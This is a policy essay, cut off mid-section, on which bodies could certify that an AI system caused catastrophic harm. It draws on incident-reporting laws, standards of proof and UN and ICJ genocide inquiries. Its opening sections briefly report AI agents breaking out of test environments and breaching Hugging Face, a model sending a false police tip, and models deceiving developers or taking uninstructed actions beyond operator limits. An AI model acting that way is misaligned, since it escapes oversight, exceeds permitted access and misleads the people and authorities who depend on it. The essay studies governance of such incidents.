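# Who should certify that an AI system has caused catastrophic harm

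## What has to be certified, and what depends on it

Certification is an authoritative finding that an event meets a stated definition, on which some consequence depends. For example, burial, inheritance and life insurance depend on a death certificate signed by a doctor. After a disaster, the certifier may be a coroner, accident investigator, minister or judge, depending on what the finding is for. Nobody has yet had to certify a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), but the prospect became less remote in 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance research organisation, describes AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) breaking out of test environments and into outside companies. In one case, agents belonging to the developer OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI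 models. No mass deaths followed, but if they had, it is unclear who would have had the authority to certify the cause.

How quickly people need the certification depends on what they will use it for. Whoever can switch the model off needs it within hours. Families and insurers can wait weeks or months if they must, and a prosecutor may need years. Reporting laws already set different deadlines, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general models), allows fifteen days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are for telling an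 authority about an incident, so they help little until someone notices it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how a model belonging to the developer Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

### Four questions in one certificate

An official who announces that "AI caused a catastrophe" has answered four questions at once:

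- What happened, and how many people did it harm?
- Did an AI system cause or enable the harm?
- Does the harm cross a threshold that a law, policy or treaty defines?
- Who is legally responsible?

In an invented case, a hospital group's computers fail for three days, and 40 patients die in that time. Doctors who review the records conclude that 12 would have lived if the systems had been working. Forensic investigators trace the failure to an extortionist who used a commercial AI model to write the attack code, after months of failing without it. The AI system therefore enabled harm that a person intended. The 12 deaths and $200 million in losses fall well short of the threshold in an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Two years later, a court convicts the extortionist, finds the hospital group negligent for running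 software that its own engineers had warned about, and clears the developer.

A certificate that said only "yes" would wrongly state that the harm met the threshold and lead the public to blame the wrong defendant, while one that said only "no" would hide the model's part in twelve deaths.

Human rights investigators already separate some of these layers. *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*, a United Nations guide for the UN's own inquiries, distinguishes factual analysis (whether and how the event occurred) from legal analysis (whether the facts amount to a violation, and perhaps to an international crime). A further step is to identify the people or entities responsible. The guide has no separate step for determining what part a particular tool played. With AI, that step is likely to be the hardest, because the developer holds much of the evidence and several people and systems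 usually contribute to the harm.

### What depends on the answer

Few consequences need all four answers. The table gives the usual position; a particular statute or insurance policy can change any cell.

| Consequence | Event and number harmed | Role of the AI system | Harm threshold | Legal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown | In outline | Provisionally, but for an identified model | No | No |
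| Compensation | Yes, victim by victim | Yes, if the scheme is for AI harm | Only if the scheme sets one | In a lawsuit, but not in a no-fault fund |
| Insurance payment | Yes | If the policy covers or excludes AI harm | If the policy sets one | For liability cover |
| Penalties on a developer | Yes | Yes, if the penalty is for the harm itself | If the law defines the breach by it | Yes |
| Criminal trial | Yes | As far as it bears on the charge | Rarely | Yes, for a named defendant |
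| International response | Yes | Yes | If an agreement sets one | Attribution to a state or group may be enough |

Emergency shutdown needs the least proof and the most speed. If officials suspend a model for a week by mistake, its users and developer lose a week, but more people may die if officials wait for a complete casualty count while the model is still doing damage. The limited evidence that justifies a shutdown would not justify a prison sentence. A shutdown still requires officials to attribute the harm to a specific system, because switching off the wrong model would not stop the harm.

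The consequences also interfere with each other. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report helps insurers see which controls reduce risk and helps courts tell a foreseeable failure from a new one. But the same report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use as evidence of liability. A developer that expects this has a reason to write a less candid report.

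### Causing, enabling and the definition of an incident

An AI system causes harm when its own action or malfunction produces it, as when an agent shuts down a power station without being told to. It *enables* harm when a person does the harm but would have failed, or done less, without the system's help. To certify that a system enabled harm, an investigator therefore has to judge what the person would have managed alone. Months of failed attempts without the system are good evidence of this, but in most cases the investigator will have less evidence and will have to estimate a stranger's skill.

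Most definitions of an AI incident don't specify how much AI must have contributed to the harm. The OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies whose definition many others borrow, counts an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. "Indirectly" covers harm that AI helped someone cause, but the definition doesn't set out how much help is enough. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, turned the phrase into a working test by keeping a record only if AI was "part of how the harm came about". A crime would pass that test if the criminal used a chatbot but would have succeeded without it. Including such cases is harmless in a research database, but the test would be much too loose for imposing a penalty.

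US federal guidance draws a sharper line that excludes enabled harm. In October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency defined a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes this as an agent taking significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action counts as instructed if the operator or any adversary directed it, so the hospital attack would not qualify. An earlier NIST proposal instead divided incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from their "misuse or malfunction". The second category covers both the extortionist's model and the runaway agent. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is still considering whether to give that category its own part of the guidance.

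Enabled harm also fits badly into existing reporting because it doesn't match the assumptions of either security or safety reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that ordinary security reporting assumes an attacker and a victim who operates the system under attack, while safety reporting is about protecting outsiders from the AI system itself. The hospital case has an attacker, but the patients didn't operate any of the systems involved, and the AI model was working as built.

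Even when no criminal is involved, saying "the AI caused it" singles out one of several factors. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts these into system factors, contextual factors (such as a malicious website the agent could reach) and the agent's own cognitive errors. The errors are the most direct cause of the harm, but they arise from the other two. An investigator who wants to prevent a repeat will list all the factors, while a court needs to know who was responsible for them.

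Definitions also differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD definition and the EU's "serious incident" require it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts near misses and alleged harm. California's SB 53 mixes the two approaches. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk, even if no harm results. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York has since adopted California's definition. A broad definition suits people who want to learn from close calls, but a certificate that triggers payment requires actual losses. Because the AI Incident Database accepts allegations, an entry in it is weak evidence that anything has been established. *Designing escalation criteria for international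 AI incident response* (2026) mentions later work on such records that added labels to show how firm a causal claim is.

How to count incidents is the least noticed difficulty. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm to many people from one model, through many separate deployments, is one incident or hundreds. *Whose Risks Count?* treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident. It tells its classifiers to keep records separate when unsure, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, while failing to merge them only leaves a duplicate. For a harm threshold, wrongly separating records is the greater risk, because it can keep each incident below the threshold. If the same flaw kills 12 people in each of ten hospitals, the deaths cross a threshold of 100 when counted as one incident of 120, but not when counted as ten incidents of 12.

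### How sure the certifier has to be

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a body may state a finding. Four standards matter here, from least to most strict.

Most UN inquiries use *reasonable grounds to believe* or the similar "reasonable suspicion". For the commission on North Korea, reasonable grounds meant a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, on which "a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person would have reason to believe" that something occurred. *Balance of probabilities*, which American lawyers call preponderance of the evidence, requires that a claim be more likely true than not, and is the normal standard in civil suits. *Clear and convincing evidence* is an American standard for civil matters with more at stake, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital. *Beyond reasonable doubt* is the standard for a criminal conviction.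 UN inquiries do not apply it, because they do not establish guilt.

Only one standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, has an obvious number, anything above 50 percent, and judges disagree on the rest. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* describes a 1971 study by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan in which about a third of the judges who responded said proof beyond reasonable doubt requires 100 percent certainty, a third said 90 or 95 percent and a third said 80 percent. A District of Columbia appeals court later drew on the study when it reversed, by two votes to one, a guilty finding that rested on one eyewitness and a certainty of "seven or eight". McCauliff, a law professor, asked all US federal judges to put figures on nine standards and concluded that the standards are ambiguous enough to confuse the people they are meant to guide.

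Stating the standard of proof as a number would probably help. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of research on jurors, found that when instructions gave the standard as a probability, verdicts for plaintiffs became rarer as the standard rose, as they should. Purely verbal definitions did not have that effect. But a percentage would capture only part of what the verbal standards require. The UN formulas also cover how reliable the evidence is and whether it fits with other material, and the United Nations guide accepts that the choice of standard may depend on what information a commission can get. The name given to a standard can also mislead. The guide lists the 2010 inquiry into the Israeli raid on a Gaza aid flotilla under balance of probabilities, although that inquiry's members wrote that they had to feel "sure of their conclusions".

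Two bodies can look at the same AI incident, reach different findings and both be right by their own standards. Reasonable grounds might justify suspending a model but could not support a conviction, and a later acquittal would not show that the suspension was a mistake.

### Who might certify, and who has the mandate

The candidates for certifying catastrophic harm are courts, expert bodies, officials, legislatures, international bodies, and developers together with the evaluators they hire. Courts can compel evidence and bind the parties, but they are slow and can act only when someone brings a case. Expert bodies understand the systems better, but they can examine only what a law or a developer allows them to see.

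Officials can act within hours, but they answer to politicians. The US government's testing unit, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), shows how an expert body can come to answer to them too. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a unit with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the unit more attention and money, but the unit would still be in an awkward position to issue a finding that embarrassed the White House.

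Legislatures write the definitions and can hold their own inquiries. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, incoming committee chairs promised investigations of AI companies, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form these would take. Internationally, little exists beyond a proposal by about 400 scientists, who called in October for a body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026, relaying Reuters). The registry would only record incidents, so someone else would still have to establish what caused them.

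Developers have the logs and the engineers, but they also have an obvious interest in the result. They may also miss the event. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Outside evaluators are somewhat more independent, but the developer largely decides what they examine as long as giving them access is voluntary.

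As of December 2026, none of these candidates appears to have had a specific mandate to certify that an AI system caused a catastrophe. This is an inference from what the main regimes require, so an obscure or unused national power could be an exception. California requires developers to report, but its officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but GovAI notes that the EU rules require no independent external investigation. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has called the AI Act sufficient for the risks from rogue AI. A White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately but is still designing the disclosure process. The three agencies' guidance on control incidents is voluntary. A bill of 18 November would set up an investigations board inside CISA, but Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers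 Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would have no enforcement power and that its reviews would not assign liability.

Ordinary courts need no special mandate to decide whether an AI system has caused catastrophic harm. A judge hearing a wrongful-death claim against a developer may have to decide whether its system could cause such harm and whether it did in that case. But a court rules only after somebody sues, and its ruling binds only the parties.

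## UN commissions of inquiry and international courts

An international commission of inquiry is a small group of experts whom governments or the United Nations appoint to establish what happened in a dispute or an atrocity. Its members collect evidence and write a report, but they cannot convict anyone or award damages. Governments designed these commissions to establish facts without deciding legal responsibility, but have repeatedly asked them to do both. Courts have had to decide how much of the commissions' findings they can use.

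### The Hague rule and the Dogger Bank

The *1899 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, adopted at a peace conference in The Hague, set the first rules for commissions of inquiry. Two governments that disagreed about facts could set up a commission by special agreement, which defined the facts to examine and the commissioners' powers. Article 14 limited the report to "a statement of facts" and left both governments free to decide what to do about it. The convention recommended commissions only for disputes that involved neither "honour nor vital interests". Either government could refuse a commission, and those that agreed to one promised to supply information only "as fully as they may think possible". AI developers today give outside evaluators access on much the same terms.

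Five years later, Britain and Russia asked a commission to do more than establish facts. In October 1904 a Russian fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan, and its admiral, Rozhdestvensky, had heard rumours of Japanese torpedo boats nearby. At about one in the morning, near the Dogger Bank, lookouts on his flagship thought they saw one, and he ordered his ships to fire. The boats were trawlers from the English port of Hull. The Russians fired for ten to twelve minutes, killing two fishermen, wounding six and sinking a boat.

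France suggested an inquiry to stop the incident from escalating. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, Britain and Russia asked a commission of five admirals, one each from the British, Russian, American, French and Austrian navies, to establish the facts. They also asked it to determine responsibility and the "degree of blame", which went beyond the fact-finding the convention provided for.

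The admirals finished in three months. Choate (1905), the American ambassador in London, sent Washington a translation of their report in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*. All five agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. The majority found that no torpedo boats had been nearby, that opening fire was "not justifiable" and that the admiral commanding the ships was responsible. The Russian commissioner disagreed, insisting that suspicious vessels had provoked the fire. The commissioners admitted that they lacked the information to explain why the ships had kept firing to port. They ended by declaring that none of this discredited the admiral's military qualities or his humanity.

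British commentators immediately noticed the softening. The Spectator (1905) read the main findings as a verdict against the admiral. *The Russian Outrage*, a February 1905 press round-up, quotes the Daily Express calling the report "political, not judicial", while the Chronicle thought England had won on the facts and Russia on the conclusions. Russia accepted the report anyway and paid about $300,000 in damages.

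The inquiry succeeded in getting victims paid and avoiding a war, but it had advantages that an AI inquiry might lack. Both governments wanted a peaceful settlement, they had agreed the questions in advance, and nobody disputed which fleet had fired. The passages on blame also look the most like a bargain between navies. When governments revised the rules in the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, they kept the fact-only rule almost word for word, as Article 35, rather than adopting the wider Dogger Bank mandate. They focused on procedure, for example by promising to use their domestic law to make witnesses appear and by providing that a report would stay valid if a commissioner refused to sign it.

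### Darfur, from report to conviction

Modern commissions usually investigate governments that did not ask for them, and their mandates often include questions of law. Darfur, in western Sudan, is the case with the longest record. From 2003, government forces and allied militias known as the Janjaweed attacked villages there while fighting a rebellion. In September 2004 the Security Council called for a commission to investigate violations by all sides, determine whether acts of genocide had occurred and identify the perpetrators. The commission had three months to do this. Its mandate covered three of the four questions that would have to be settled to certify an AI catastrophe.

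The International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur (2005) started from two facts it considered beyond dispute: 1.65 million people were displaced within Darfur and more than 200,000 others had fled to Chad, and attackers had destroyed villages across all three Darfur states. Sudanese officials told the commissioners that any attacks by government forces were counter-insurgency operations. The commissioners found that most attacks had deliberately and indiscriminately targeted civilians, and that rebels were probably present in very few of the villages. They held the government and the Janjaweed responsible for crimes under international law.

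The commissioners required only reasonable suspicion to name a suspect, and they described their findings as an assessment of likely suspects. They kept the names out of the public report because the suspects had not been tried, the commission could not prosecute, and witnesses might face reprisals. The commission sent a sealed file to the UN Secretary-General for a prosecutor to use.

Genocide was the hardest part of the mandate because it depends on intent. *UN Commission's Report on Violations of International Humanitarian Law in Darfur* (Kirgis, 2005) explains that mass killing is genocide only if the killers intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The commissioners concluded that the Sudanese government had not pursued a policy of genocide, because those who planned the attacks seemed to want to drive people from their homes to fight the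 rebels. Some individuals, including officials, might still have acted with genocidal intent, but the commissioners wrote that "only a competent court" could decide that, case by case.

The commission thus decided the question of genocide for the government but declined to decide it for individuals. The Los Angeles Times headline, *U.N. Report Says Darfur Violence Is Not Genocide*, left out that distinction. The commissioners had foreseen that their finding might be misread and warned that crimes against humanity could be just as serious as genocide. Lawyers also doubted the commission's reasoning. *Darfur and the ‘Odious Scourge’* (2006) points out that the commission essentially looked for a plan or policy, and *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur & Genocidal Intent* (2006) examines whether its finding on intent was justified. If an official body found that an AI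 disaster was "not catastrophic" under some statute, the public would probably take this to mean that nothing very bad had happened.

Above all, the commissioners recommended that the Security Council refer Darfur to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals. Sudan had not joined the court, so the ICC prosecutor needed the Council's authority. Louise Arbour, the UN human rights chief, told the Council that a referral was "the only credible way" to bring the perpetrators to justice, according to UN News' *Sudan cannot be trusted to tackle Darfur war crimes* (2005). The United States opposed the court but abstained, and the referral passed.

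| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council requests a commission | September 2004 | |
| Commission reports | January 2005 | 4 months |
| Council refers Darfur to the ICC | March 2005 | 2 months |
| ICC judges issue a warrant for Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a Janjaweed leader | April 2007 | 2 years 1 month |
| Judges issue a warrant for President Omar al-Bashir, without a genocide charge | March 2009 | 1 year 10 months |
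| Judges issue a second warrant for Bashir, for genocide | July 2010 | 1 year 4 months |
| Abd-Al-Rahman surrenders | June 2020 | 9 years 11 months |
| Judges convict Abd-Al-Rahman | October 2025 | 5 years 4 months |

The two arrest warrants for Bashir differed because the judges applied different standards of proof. In 2009 a majority of the pre-trial judges refused to include genocide because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable conclusion from the prosecutor's material. The appeals judges reversed that decision in 2010 because the pre-trial judges had in effect demanded the proof needed for a conviction. An arrest warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime. The pre-trial judges then applied this lower standard and issued the second warrant, which added three counts of genocide.

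A commission had found no genocidal policy in Darfur, but five years later judges found reasonable grounds to suspect the head of state, Bashir, of genocide there. No trial has settled which finding was right. Sudan had still not handed Bashir over when judges convicted Abd-Al-Rahman of 27 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity, and prosecutors had not charged Abd-Al-Rahman with genocide.

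The conviction came more than twenty years after the commission's report, and about thirteen of those years passed between the warrant for Abd-Al-Rahman and his surrender. The commission and the Council together took six months, so the delay is a poor guide to how long fact-finding takes. An AI developer with offices, staff and bank accounts would be much easier to bring before a court than a militia leader in hiding, although an extortionist who used the developer's model might not be.

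### Myanmar and Gaza: commissions that used the word

Later commissions went further in their legal findings than the Darfur commissioners had. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began what it called "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, after insurgents attacked police and army posts. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. A year later, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 governments, concluded on reasonable grounds that the facts allowed an inference of genocidal intent. The mission named the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, among the generals whom prosecutors should investigate for genocide, but left the question of their guilt to a competent court.

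In September 2025 another of the council's commissions was much less reserved, concluding that Israel had committed genocide against Palestinians in Gaza. Its three members, led by the former UN human rights chief Navi Pillay, found four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, including killing members of the group and imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy it. They based their finding of intent on statements by Israeli leaders and on the pattern of conduct, from which they considered genocidal intent the only reasonable inference. Israel, which had refused to cooperate with the commission from the start, called the report "distorted and false" and demanded that the council abolish the commission.

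The Gaza commissioners borrowed that test of intent from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states. But their commission was not a court, and its report could not bind Israel. Israel chose not to take part, so it did not present a defence or cross-examine witnesses. The commissioners therefore inferred intent without hearing the best case for another explanation.

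Israel is making that argument at the ICJ, where South Africa sued it for genocide in December 2023. According to JNS's *World court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*, Israel argues in its written defence, filed in March 2026, that its campaign targeted Hamas and other armed groups after the attack of 7 October 2023. The court has issued interim orders but has not decided whether genocide occurred. South Africa's reply is due in November 2027 and Israel's answer in May 2029, so a judgment before 2030 looks unlikely.

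### How the International Court of Justice weighs the reports

The ICJ considers how a UN report was produced and has never treated one as proof simply because the UN published it. In *DRC v. Uganda* (2005), about Uganda's military involvement in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Court was cautious about material prepared specially for the case or drawn from a single source. It preferred evidence from people with direct knowledge, especially admissions that hurt the side making them. Some of the best evidence against Uganda came from a judicial inquiry that its own government had set up under Justice David Porter. The Court gave this inquiry special attention because experienced judges had cross-examined the witnesses.

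Two years later, in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the court said that a report's value depends on the neutrality of its source, the process that produced it and the quality of its content. The judges gave considerable authority to a UN Secretary-General's report on the massacre at Srebrenica because it was careful, independent and drew on a range of sources. They found the trial judgments of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal "highly persuasive" because lawyers had tested the evidence there. The court required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide itself. On that basis, it held that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, and that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent it.

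In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), each country accused the other before the International Court of Justice of committing genocide during the wars of the 1990s. The judges gave no weight to witness statements that nobody had signed or later confirmed. They accepted that both sides had committed killings and other acts listed in the Genocide Convention, but dismissed both claims because intent to destroy a group was not the only reasonable inference from those acts.

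On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice found a state responsible for committing genocide for the first time. The Gambia had sued Myanmar over the Rohingya, backed by the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mainly Muslim countries. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports a vote of nine to six. Myanmar must facilitate the safe return of refugees and has two years to report on restitution and propose compensation, for which the court set no amount. The judgment establishes the state's responsibility but does not decide whether any individual commander is guilty.

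In the International Court of Justice case between The Gambia and Myanmar, most of the key evidence came from outside fact-finders, above all the UN mission and the evidence mechanism that succeeded it. Michael Becker, a human rights lawyer at Trinity College Dublin, noted in an interview published in translation by the Burmese news outlet DVB that the judges heard only four eyewitnesses and one expert in person. The table of contents of the court's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) lists separate passages on the mission and the mechanism, followed by one on Myanmar's failure to cooperate.

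The judges treated the mission and the mechanism differently, as the international lawyer Marko Milanovic explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026). The mission's standard of proof was reasonable grounds to believe, which called for "some caution", but the judges considered its methods rigorous and found it on the whole even more credible than similar sources in earlier cases. The mechanism had collected its evidence with proof beyond reasonable doubt in mind, and the judges gave its reports considerable weight. The court itself again required fully conclusive evidence, which Milanovic regards as practically the same as the criminal standard.

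A report written to a low standard of proof can thus help prove a case at a higher one, if the investigators show their methods and other evidence supports their findings. This is probably the most useful lesson from these cases for anyone designing an AI inquiry. Investigators who need to publish quickly can do so on reasonable grounds without weakening a later lawsuit. But they have to record where each fact came from and how they checked it, because judges may read the report eight years later.

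The court also reached its finding without an exact death toll, though the judges considered an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths supported by the evidence, according to *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), a summary by the law firm Aceris Law. A certifier applying a harm threshold could often do the same, because a well-supported minimum is enough to establish, for example, that more than 100 people died.

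### Agreement on the facts, disagreement on the label

The nine judges in the majority and the six dissenters disagreed about intent. The majority considered the wider context, the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, the sexual violence and attacks on children, and the systematic nature of the operations. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that they rejected counter-insurgency and forced displacement as alternative explanations. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide based on the judgment and the joint dissent, the dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. However, they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of what the army had done.

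The judges agreed on the test but disagreed about which inferences the evidence permitted. In *The Only Reasonable Inference*, Klamberg (2026) stresses that they all distinguished between genocidal intent being the only reasonable inference and its being the army's only intention. An army can intend both to defeat insurgents and to destroy a people. Klamberg argues that courts need a method for testing whether an alternative explanation has support and whether it excludes genocide.

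That dispute has a fairly close counterpart in AI. Investigators may agree on what a model did and how many people died, but disagree about whether the developer "knew" of a danger or whether the model "materially" helped a criminal. Better logs will settle some of these disagreements, but others are about what a legal term requires, which forensic work can't settle.

The majority also rejected some of The Gambia's allegations. They found three of the four kinds of genocidal act it alleged: killing, causing serious harm and imposing measures to prevent births. They found no conclusive proof of the fourth, imposing destructive conditions of life. The court rejected, by fourteen votes to one, the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide.

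The obvious weakness is that the court is slow. The judgment came nine years after the killings and seven years after The Gambia sued. But the court issued interim orders in January 2020, about ten weeks after the case began, requiring Myanmar to protect the Rohingya and preserve evidence. To issue them, the judges needed to find only that the rights at stake were plausible and that irreparable harm was a real risk. In 2026 they held that Myanmar had broken the order to preserve evidence.

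A similar early order to preserve an AI developer's logs and model versions could matter more than the eventual ruling, since logs are easy to delete. But the ICJ could not enforce the order itself. Regan notes in *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* that the court's orders go to the Security Council, which might not act on them.

### Case files without a verdict

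The mechanism whose reports the ICJ trusted most belongs to a newer kind of body, which grew out of deadlock over Syria. A UN commission had documented crimes there since 2011, but in 2014 Russia and China vetoed a referral to the ICC. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism instead. Its staff collect, preserve and analyse evidence of serious crimes and prepare files for prosecutors and courts that have jurisdiction. Much of the demand for its work has come from European countries that prosecute Syrian suspects found on their territory. Other inspectors investigated who was responsible for chemical attacks.

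The Human Rights Council set up a similar mechanism for Myanmar in September 2018, and the fact-finding mission gave it the evidence it had collected. The mission had interviewed witnesses and told the public what it believed had happened, whereas the mechanism's staff build files on particular crimes and suspects. They have to record who handled each item, look for evidence both for and against the suspect, and get a witness's consent before sharing a statement.

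Neither mechanism issues a verdict, but the one for Myanmar publishes some analysis. In 2024 it released a study of how the military had used a covert network of Facebook pages to spread hatred of the Rohingya. The ICJ later found that the military had organised such a network and took this into account when assessing intent. Of the work in these cases, this study most resembles an AI investigation, because investigators had to reconstruct the network from data held by a technology company.

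Apart from its standing with judges, the model has two advantages for AI incidents. A developer has less reason to fight a body that announces no verdict, and a regulator, an insurer and a court can all use the same file. But the model leaves the public without an answer. If 5,000 people die in an attack that a chatbot may have helped someone plan, "we are preparing files" will not satisfy anyone for long, and some other body will offer an answer instead.

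### Should a commission apply legal labels?

In 2012, Dapo Akande and Hannah Tonkin asked whether commissions of inquiry were a new form of adjudication. In a 2014 article on these commissions, Larissa van den Herik examined the tension between finding facts and applying international law.

Those who want commissions to limit themselves to fact-finding worry mostly about procedure. A commission may have a few dozen staff, no power to compel witnesses and no access to the country under investigation. The accused often do not take part. Yet when a commission announces "genocide" or "crimes against humanity", the public takes this as a judgment, and readers unfamiliar with the "reasonable grounds" standard of proof will not discount it. If a court later disagrees, both bodies may lose credibility. The appointing body also matters because the members of the Human Rights Council are governments,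 which vote on whom to investigate. A hostile government can easily use this to dismiss a commission's conclusion, even if the evidence is sound.

The most common reply is that a court may never rule. Many states have not accepted the jurisdiction of any court that could hear the case. Even when cases were heard, the Darfur case took two decades and the Myanmar case nine years. A more technical argument is that investigators cannot decide which facts to collect without some law in mind. Unless they know that genocide requires intent to destroy a group, they will count burned houses and fail to ask whether soldiers spared the neighbouring village. The Darfur commissioners gave their view on genocide because the Security Council had asked for it.

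The ICJ's own case law provides a third reason. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the judges held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will occur. If governments had to wait for a final judgment before calling the killing genocide, the duty would arise too late to protect the victims. Someone has to make a provisional legal assessment while the killing continues, and a commission that has interviewed hundreds of survivors is better placed to do it than most foreign ministries.

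On balance, the evidence favours letting commissions apply the law provisionally, as long as they keep that assessment in a separate part of the report and state the standard they used. The best support comes from the Myanmar case, where the mission discussed genocide in 2018 and the judges still relied on its facts while reaching their own view on the law. However, this is only one case, and the mission had been fairly restrained. The Gaza report will be a harder test because it went further and the accused state disputes much more of what it found.

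Pillay's career shows that the same lawyer can serve well on both a commission and a court. She chaired the Gaza commission and sat in the Myanmar case as an ad hoc judge, an extra judge whom a party may appoint. As a judge, though, she heard counsel for Myanmar argue the other side before she voted with the majority.

### Governments that decide for themselves

Governments can also declare a genocide without waiting for a commission or court, but Britain has long refused to. Its stated policy is that competent courts, rather than governments or non-judicial bodies, should decide whether genocide has occurred. In April 2021 the House of Commons voted that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region, but ministers kept to the policy. In August 2023 they recognised that Islamic State had committed genocide against the Yazidis, a religious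 minority in Iraq, after German courts had convicted an Islamic State member.

In the United States, the Secretary of State can simply announce a determination of genocide. Colin Powell did so for Darfur on 9 September 2004, nine days before the Security Council asked for its commission. State Department investigators had interviewed more than 1,100 refugees in Chad. Powell inferred genocidal intent from the pattern of attacks, but four months later the UN commissioners interpreted the same pattern as counter-insurgency. He also told the Senate that "no new action is dictated by this determination", a legally defensible position that weakened his announcement.

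Determinations save time, though less than one might expect. Canada's parliament called the Rohingya killings genocide in September 2018, thirteen months after the operations began. The US government did so in March 2022, and the ICJ reached the same conclusion in November 2026. Sanctions can follow a determination immediately. When Antony Blinken determined in January 2025 that the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed, had committed genocide, the US Treasury sanctioned the group's leader the same day.

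Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a determination rests on evidence. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. *Foreign Policy* magazine later reported that the State Department's own lawyers had thought the evidence insufficient to prove genocide. Antony Blinken, his successor from the other party, agreed with Pompeo, so the declaration had support beyond the outgoing administration. Neither man had to publish the legal analysis or answer the lawyers' objections in public.

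Britain's approach avoids this problem but has another in the same case. China has not joined the ICC and does not accept the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes under the Genocide Convention, so no international court is likely to rule on Xinjiang. A government that waits for a ruling may never have to give an answer.

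## Chemical weapons in Syria: separating what happened from who did it

During the Syrian civil war, governments split the job of certifying a chemical attack between inspectors, who established whether someone had used a chemical weapon, and a separate body, which then looked for the culprit. The division grew out of what the Syrian government and its ally Russia would accept. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus and, by the US government's estimate, killed more than 1,400 people. UN inspectors were already in the city and confirmed the sarin within four weeks. But the UN disarmament chief, Angela Kane, described their task as finding out "whether, not who" in remarks published by the OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria.

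Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements. After reports of chlorine attacks, the OPCW's Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission in April 2014. Its mandate, too, was limited to determining whether toxic chemicals had been used as weapons, not who had used them. Article IX of the convention provides for a stronger inquiry that examines whether a member state has used a chemical weapon (International Peace Institute, 2017). The Syria mission instead relied on the Director-General's general authority and worked on terms he had agreed with the Syrian government.

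### The joint mechanism and the vetoes

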